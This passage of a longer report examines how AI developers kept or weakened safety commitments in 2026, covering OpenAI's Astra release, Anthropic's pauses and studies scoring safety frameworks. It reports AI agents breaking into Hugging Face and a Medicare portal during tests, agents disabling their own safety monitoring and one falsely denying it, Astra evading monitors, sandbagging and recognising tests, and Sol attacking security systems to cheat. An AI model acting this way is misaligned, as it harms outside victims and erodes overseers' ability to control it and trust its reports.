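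| An update to the framework, "expected" before any model reached this level | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework |
| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Isolated the model's working environments, encrypted saved copies and monitored all its use of tools |
| Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
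| Public disclosure of the tests and the reasoning | Published the system card with the model, including a summary of an internal report on safeguards |

The halt is the one requirement that OpenAI may not have met. OpenAI listed its new controls in the same announcement as the finding, so it could argue that it had specified them at once and that the duty to halt had ended almost immediately. It could also point out that until 1 September it had only been unable to rule out Critical. For a model forecast to reach that level, OpenAI had asked for additional safeguards and extreme caution, but not clearly for a halt.

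Both arguments fit the wording, but they make the rule look rather weak, because a company that must stop only until it has written a standard can start again as soon as it writes one. Under the framework, the standard was apparently meant to be in place before it was needed, but OpenAI did not manage that. Still, the rule had some effect. On 18 August, eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman presented the slowdown as something the company had always said it would do.

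OpenAI says that its two-week pause in some frontier training followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. It also held back its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, until 28 August. Accounts of the episode often merge the two pauses. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), for example, says that OpenAI paused its biggest training run because it found that Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI cited both the break-in and the Astra finding when it explained the slowdown, so it is hard to know how much training it would have stopped because of the Critical rating alone.

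The case for release rested on better behaviour and more layers of protection. In a set of attempts to talk the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may have behaved well in some of these tests only because it recognised them, which makes the results less reassuring. According to Rodriguez, the researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell it was being tested around half the time.

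OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a second weakness, which was that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed the model to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Rodriguez says that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-aligned model so far, since a model can do better on the tests while testers become less sure what the tests mean.

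The released product is also more restricted than "general release" suggests. On a test of building demonstration attacks, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders, completed 92%. OpenAI's arrangement was much like Anthropic's, with a guarded model for everyone and a less guarded one for selected users. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to customers' agents, but warned that the monitor could miss misbehaviour and that harm might occur before it intervened. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described this as a company warning about a model and releasing it anyway. That description is fair but incomplete, because OpenAI's framework never promised to keep a Critical model from the public, only to reduce the risk sufficiently first.

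### Removing a dangerous ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model worse at hacking. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

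The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests that hacking skill may grow out of general skill at coding and reasoning, which might explain why the effect was so small. If so, a developer cannot remove much of it by deleting the pages that mention attacks, and removing the general skill would ruin the product. Kimi remained a very good product. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December it ranked first among models with downloadable weights on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

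Moonshot identified the problem and chose the remedy itself. It had not signed the Seoul commitments, and the Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 contains no promise to withhold a model, so neither would have stopped it from releasing the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot deserves some credit for acting at all, especially as the change made its test results look worse.

Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and a filter on its servers has no effect on copies that run elsewhere. For a model like this, changing the training data has an advantage over filters because knowledge the model never acquired is harder to restore, though someone with enough computing power and the right material could train the model further.

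Publishing the weights also makes this the easiest of the five cases for outsiders to check. Anyone with the hardware can run a hacking test on the released model without Moonshot's permission. But confirming the 90.5% figure would require a copy of the model from before the change.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced three measures in an essay. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

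The shortfall is harder to identify here than in the other cases. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and there was no credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic had instead raised the standard it wanted to meet before training a more capable model, and found that its security and alignment work fell short. It moved more than 100 additional employees to that work and set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of these were probably trivial, but the number makes the decision to wait easier to understand.

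No commitment required these measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as first steps towards following a law that Amodei would like Congress to pass. According to Tech Trenches, the law would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, at least four times as long as Anthropic is waiting voluntarily. Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

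The 14-day wait is unusual because it restricts internal use, which most promises barely mention. It exempts research on alignment, security and safety, but much of that work is hard to separate from ordinary AI research. For example, a better way to train a model to follow instructions makes the model both safer and more useful. The company decides which projects are exempt.

In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be off by a good deal. But a small number is plausible, since Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and other developers have not stopped. The delay may do more good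 by protecting the weights of the next model than by slowing AI progress.

Tech Trenches made the most pointed criticism, that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. The blog also noted that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October, listing it as a risk to investors in the filing for its share sale. This helps Anthropic's credibility in one respect, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Even this critic concluded that the company had probably moved something. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so its newest products were already on sale when the pause in releases became public. The pause probably cost Anthropic little in the first few weeks, though it may still be costly if it lasts.

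Outside evaluators might eventually be able to check more. Anthropic has agreed to give six METR staff access close to an employee's, as embedded evaluators. In an earlier METR project, four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so the public cannot test the conclusion.

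### Failures during internal use and testing

The worst documented failures of 2026 began during testing, not with a decision about release. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test. They behaved much like a coding agent that uses a password it happens to find to finish its task, but with far more skill. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models also began in test environments, and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

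Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards already on its customers' models would have prevented the break-in. The models under test did not have the same safeguards, because OpenAI's framework requires tests of dangerous abilities to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so that the company can see everything an attacker might get from it. A developer that keeps its promise to test thoroughly will therefore sometimes run its most dangerous system with a goal that involves hacking and without some of the usual protections, and must rely on the test environment to contain it.

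OpenAI's monitoring was also too limited. It focused on internal deployment and the largest training runs, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not covered every use of models with tools. After the break-in, the company stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

Anthropic also stopped some work, but disclosed this later. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the company revealed on 1 September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July; in one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. It also moved around 150 product engineers to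 security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

These pauses seem inconsistent with what Anthropic had said in the meantime. Axios reported that in mid-August Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. The two statements can both be true, because Anthropic described the pauses as affecting only some training environments. But anyone comparing the two companies in August would have concluded that OpenAI had slowed down and Anthropic had seen no need to.

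By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The cases are troubling either way, because monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had strengthened after July.

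The Australian case raised a different problem, late disclosure. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay is harder to excuse than the breach because people decide when to tell a system's owner about a breach, whereas a developer may not foresee what its agent will do.

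Existing commitments barely covered these incidents. OpenAI's framework required protection against a misbehaving model before "large-scale internal deployment", but a company could argue that a test is not deployment. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House Accord sets a deadline for telling an outside victim. The Accord's clause against unintended access to other systems came after most of the incidents.

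A break-in leaves evidence outside the developer's control, because the victim has its own logs. Hugging Face, for example, could examine its own systems. But a victim must at least know that there is something to look for, and for about three months the Australian government relied on OpenAI for that information.

### Which options developers choose

These developers added safeguards, limited who could use the model, or paused some of the work, and they described nearly every restriction as temporary. None announced that it had deleted a model or given one up for good. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical. In practice, each developer has decided how long to wait.

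Developers have also preferred options that let their own staff keep using the model. Anthropic's engineers worked with Mythos while the public could not, and OpenAI kept Astra in use for work that met its new controls. Even the 14-day wait allows safety research on a new model from the first day. If the developer of the coding agent followed these examples, it would probably let staff keep using the agent under a monitor, add some restrictions, and sell it a few weeks later. That might be sensible if the monitor worked.

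Of the five cases, only the last involved documented break-ins at outside organisations, and most of those came before general release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, as were the Claude models in Anthropic's four incidents. Conditions on release could not have prevented the break-ins during testing. These incidents do not prove that testing is more dangerous than release, because incidents during testing are more likely to be discovered. A developer can read the logs of its own tests, whereas a customer who uses a released model for a crime has every reason to hide it.

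Developers also disclosed dangerous abilities faster than dangerous behaviour. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra a day after reaching it. Anthropic took about a month to reveal that it had paused training after its incidents, and many of the cases that OpenAI published in the autumn were several months old. Some of the difference is due to the time it takes to investigate an incident. Incentives may explain some of the rest, because a company that announces a dangerously capable model also advertises the model's abilities, while it gains much less from publicising a break-in.

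## How well have the commitments been kept?

Most attempts to check developers' promises rely on what the developers publish, which makes a broken promise hard to recognise. Suppose the coding agent's developer promised to protect the agent's weights from theft and has published nothing on the subject since. It may have done nothing, or it may have excellent security and keep quiet because a detailed description would help a thief. The promise may also have been too vague for anyone to say what would count as breaking it. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is the case.

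Ratings of AI companies also tend to conflate whether a company published a policy, whether the policy is any good, and whether the company followed it. Outsiders can read a policy much more easily than they can observe whether a company follows it, so a company that ignores an excellent policy will usually score higher than one that fully follows a weak policy, even though only the second has kept its word.

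### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 White House pledge. The researchers scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined the original 15 in July 2024. They used 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the pledge's eight commitments. For each question, a company got a point if it had published enough to show that it did what the phrase described, and zero if its documents fell short or the researchers found none. They counted only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

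Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement rate is modest for yes-or-no questions, since two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the pledge, which seems right, because it is not obvious what a company would have to do, or stop doing, to "advance privacy".

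OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53.3%, based on individual scores that add up to 256 of 480 points. Different versions of the paper give averages between 52% and 54%, and the published conference version gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The members may have tried harder, but they are also large developers with staff to write reports, and the forum publishes technical guidance partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Several of the low scorers hardly build models, so parts of the pledge were a poor fit for them.

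### How one commitment became a score

The commitment to protect model weights produced the study's most quoted result, an average of 17%. Wang and colleagues divided it into three indicators.

| Indicator | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|
| Stores and works with the weights in a suitably secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Runs a programme to detect threats from insiders | Anthropic |
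| Gives access to the weights only to staff who need it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%. Elsewhere in the same paper, the average is 22.9%, or 11 points. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which has three points on the score sheet in the full version by Wang and colleagues but is listed in the text among eleven companies with none. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall picture, but the average deserves some caution because one company's score can move it by six percentage points.

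It matters more that companies score zero when the researchers find no relevant evidence. Adobe, which makes design software, got zero on all three indicators for this reason. It may have poor security, or it may have good security that it hasn't described publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that full openness about security could undermine it. They also point out that every point was earned by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

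Adobe's score on the first five commitments shows how much a result can depend on counting missing evidence as zero. Adobe got 6 points on the 16 indicators for these commitments, or 38%. It got four of its ten zeros because the researchers found no evidence, and the other six because they judged what they found insufficient. For example, Adobe tests its image generator internally but did not make clear which risks the tests cover. If the four indicators without evidence are treated as unknown and left out, Adobe has 6 points out of 12, or 50%. If Adobe was doing all four, its score would be 10 out of 16, or 63%.

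It makes more sense to report a range than to count the unknowns as zeros or drop them. On weight security, the companies showed that they had done 17% of what they promised, and the true figure could be a good deal higher. If every zero on that commitment came from silence, dropping the unknowns would raise the average to 100%, because only successes would remain. Under that method, a company could also raise its score by deleting web pages.

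The scoring was much more lenient elsewhere. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points despite making no systems that generate either. Leaving this commitment out would lower the overall average from 53% to 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

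The 53% therefore roughly measures how much companies have shown the public, not the share of promises they have kept. We also can't tell from it whether the pledge changed anything. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which companies selling a product would do without being asked.

Critics who drew on other kinds of evidence were often harsher. A year after the pledge, researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that companies had repeatedly failed to meet their commitments. He said OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with the models themselves. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment as of the end of that year. OpenAI may have changed its scheme in between, or Wang and colleagues may have read the promise more leniently.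 Stein-Perlman conceded that the wording was loose enough for a bounty with many exclusions to comply.

Stein-Perlman also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the pledge mentions. Meta replied that it did not run that test but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which might be a precursor to self-copying. Disputes over the 2023 pledge are rarely more precise than this one, in which both sides agreed on what Meta had done but disagreed on whether it was close enough to satisfy the pledge.

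### Who published the frameworks promised at Seoul?

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the French summit of February 2025, a deadline that makes the promise easy to check. In September 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung counted four companies that had published one and another 13 that had promised to (*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*). METR's index, from around the time of the summit, lists eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The deadline apparently helped, since seven of the eleven seem to have appeared within about five months, and Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the month it fell.

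xAI met the deadline only in part. It posted a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened, and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The revised version came out in August.

Seven other companies in METR's index had published nothing: the three Chinese signatories, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Two more had published something different. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices.

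Nvidia has since published a framework, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists. Most of the others have not. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how frameworks change, Zhu (2026) found twelve developers with a published framework by September 2026, the same number that METR had counted nine months earlier. That leaves eight of the 20 companies in METR's index without one, about nineteen months after the deadline. Several of the eight are far behind the most advanced developers, so their missing frameworks matter less. The absence is harder to excuse for Mistral, Europe's leading developer, or for Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

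On this evidence, roughly three in five signatories have kept the simplest promise made at Seoul, which was to write a document, and some of them were late. This is not an encouraging sign of how companies will behave when keeping a promise means giving up a product.

### Are the frameworks any good?

A company could keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing one with very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it records a score, supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

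Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
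| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column shows that a company could triple the median score with existing practices, so the low scores are not just a result of judging a young industry by the standards of nuclear power. The difference is largest in governance, where other industries have long experience that AI companies could use. Even so, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior post responsible for risk.

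The low scores on analysis matter directly for unready systems. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If the coding agent's developer commits to releasing the agent only at an acceptable level of risk, without defining "acceptable", it can count any release as keeping the commitment.

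Stelling and colleagues state most of the study's limits themselves. They scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, not how good it was, and they warn that a company's written commitments may not match its practice. The scoring also involves judgement. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the benchmark from which they derived the criteria. A company with a different idea of good risk management could fairly object to parts of the test, but it would find it harder to defend a policy that doesn't say who can stop a release.

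Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80% for how much it has disclosed about a short list of modest promises. Stelling and colleagues gave it 34% for how its framework compares with an ambitious ideal. The scores don't conflict, because they measure different things, and they don't show that Anthropic is "80% compliant" or "34% safe".

### Have companies weakened their promises?

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that AI companies were retreating from their safety commitments. These reports, including WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), are based on one study, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment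 and governance, and added the companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI came second with 2.28 points out of about 4, which the institute calls a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

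The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic, for instance, replaced a firm promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the same pattern at the other companies suggests Anthropic was not the only cause.

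The grades are less useful than this finding. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The grades also combine whether a company has published something with how good it is. On safety frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having a framework, partly because they had signed other commitments. That is one step below the grade for xAI, which has written a framework.

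The institute is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One of these reviewers, computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's online summary that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This goes further than the evidence. The revised policies leave room for such a release, which is bad enough, but they don't show that companies plan one.

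Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their weights. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls their circumstances require, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The point about concentrated power has some merit, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no framework. A company can release weights and still say which dangerous abilities would make it stop, and Meta, Google and others have written policies that cover open release.

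Zhu's study is a useful check on the reviewers' impressions because Zhu counted changes in the text. The corpus contains 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks. Zhu took twelve pairs of successive versions, from seven companies, and traced 710 commitments through them. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, or how strongly it bound the company.

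Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research used to refer to "substantially accelerating" progress, such as doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The newer text refers only to "historical rates", which makes the threshold harder to measure. Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as sharper, and in other respects they may have been.

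The 75% figure excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added. With those included, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. This is a fairer description of how the documents changed overall, although it counts a new reporting duty and the loss of a promise to pause equally. For example, Zhu found that Meta's 2026 revision contained 57 additions and strengthened more commitments than it weakened, while the institute's reviewers thought that Meta had backed away from pausing. Both can be true, but for a system that is not ready, the promise to pause matters more than most of the additions.

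Zhu also checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. Companies published such accounts for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The companies left out 118 of the changes (30%). For another 134, they named the general kind of commitment but did not say what had happened to it. In total, they omitted or vaguely described 64% of the changes, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026.

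Zhu does not claim that companies hid anything on purpose, and the people who summarize changes may just be more eager to mention what they added. The measurement is also limited because Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Versions of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding and all of the independent checks. The models' coding closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker. It matched much less well on whether a company had properly announced a change, where agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The finding on weakening is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure.

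Compliance is harder to judge when companies revise their commitments, because a promise that has been removed no longer appears in the policy being checked. An auditor who compares the coding agent's developer with the current version of its policy may find nothing wrong, even though a customer who read last year's version has good reason to complain. Some companies also make it difficult to compare versions. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a document without changing its address or version label, and two of those changes were material.

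### Late and missing safety reports

The best-documented accusations of broken promises concern safety reports, because outsiders can see when a model was released and when its report appeared. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card, a short report on the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. It had earlier said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish the report when the model was generally available.

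The text of the Seoul commitments gives Google's position some support, because it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. But members of the public, including criminals, could use the experimental version. If a company can postpone the report by labeling a model experimental, it controls when its commitment begins to apply.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate one. This may well have been correct, as OpenAI already had more capable models on the market. But the case shows how the loophole in the definition of "frontier AI" lets a developer decide that a popular new model falls outside the commitment. Critics then have to dispute the definition before they can discuss the model's safety.

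Neither dispute established that the company had released a dangerous model. A late report is still a failing, because customers and researchers need the information while deciding whether to rely on the model. But it is weak evidence about whether the company tested the model properly, and even weaker evidence about what the company would have done with a bad result.

### Has anyone tested the promise to hold a system back?

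The studies contain very little on the promise that matters most for an unready system, which is to hold it back. The White House pledge never included that promise, so none of the 30 indicators used by Wang and colleagues measures whether a company kept it. The closest one covers whether the company reported the results of test attacks meant to judge if its model was fit for release. A company could earn that point by publishing poor results and releasing the model anyway.

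Stelling and colleagues looked at what the frameworks say about pausing and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found the same problem at Google DeepMind, where outsiders cannot tell which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. These findings help show who has the power to stop, but not whether anyone has used it.

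Testing the promise directly would require a system that fell short, a commitment that clearly applied to it, and someone outside the company who could examine both. Only the Astra case came close in 2026, and OpenAI's rule on halting development was too loosely worded to show whether the company had kept it. No clear promise required Anthropic to restrict Mythos, so its decision to do so is evidence of the company's judgement rather than of whether its commitments constrain it.

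Internal use is even harder to check. According to the institute, OpenAI was the only company that disclosed how its external tests related to internal deployment, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. If the testers had found the model unready for staff to use, they would have found out too late. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, since the other companies may have done the same or worse without saying so.

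The most suggestive evidence on release comes from a leak, a kind of source that Wang and colleagues excluded. Transformer recounted that an OpenAI employee told the Washington Post the company had rushed its testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week, and had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI denied cutting corners. If the employee was right, the tests may have had little bearing on whether OpenAI released the model. Even then, the company may not have broken any written commitment, because it did run tests and nobody has shown that the model crossed a threshold.

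Outsiders can miss a kept commitment as easily as a broken one. If a developer found in 2024 that a model was too dangerous to release and withheld it without telling anyone, it complied with the Seoul commitments, but no study would have given it credit.

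## Can a promise to stop survive competition?

In September 2023, Anthropic made one of the industry's clearest promises to stop. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, apparently without ever having had to stop. Its main reason was that a developer that stops alone may fall behind rivals that continue. If Anthropic is right, a promise to stop is worth little unless rivals make the same promise and each can tell whether the others are keeping it.

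### How the pause promise changed

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set stricter safeguards for more capable models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for a level. According to GovAI, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

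Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but greatly widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The pause promise therefore depended on what rivals did for its last sixteen months, although few outsiders seem to have read it that way.

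The 2025 changes were smaller. In March, Anthropic added new thresholds but dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models at the current one. In May, it decided that its security standard for ASL-3, the third safety level, need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the relevant biological threat came much more from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards than from the few employees able to steal weights. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also put ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time that month. When a company edits a standard just as it starts to apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or making the standard easier to meet.

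On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that threshold with a higher one, set at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

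The same rewrite removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now lists some safeguards that it will maintain whatever its rivals do, and a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" on its own. Later versions have not restored the promise. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause, as any company is without a policy, and in version 3.4, from July, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it.

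### Anthropic's case for dropping the promise

The danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, and a company that pauses controls only its own contribution. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if the company paused while careless rivals carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

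When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it gave two further reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Such inconclusive evidence was unlikely to persuade a rival or a government to act. Second, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

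Many people in the industry share Anthropic's view of the competition. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to The Decoder, the statement's central claim was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

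These people know the pressure at first hand, but the claim also gives them an excuse not to act. It is too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training that summer without waiting for anyone else. A leading company can evidently stop part of its work for a few weeks, but none has yet stopped for long enough to lose its position, which the old promise might have required.

Anthropic's argument relies on marginal risk, the risk one developer's system adds when other developers' systems are already in use. This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. Suppose three companies already sell coding agents that can break into a poorly defended network. A fourth agent gives a criminal little that the other three don't, so it adds little risk of misuse. But if the new agent uses a password it finds and wrecks a customer's database, that harm is in addition to any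 the other agents cause.

Loss of control works the same way. If two developers each run an independent 10% risk of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one loss of control is 19%, so the second developer nearly doubles the risk. If every developer goes ahead because its own contribution is small, none of them will stop, however large the total risk becomes.

Under Anthropic's own rules, if it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain in a public risk report how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals. Its board and its oversight trust must also approve. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use this argument quietly, but it can satisfy all of them and still go ahead.

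### Did Anthropic break its word?

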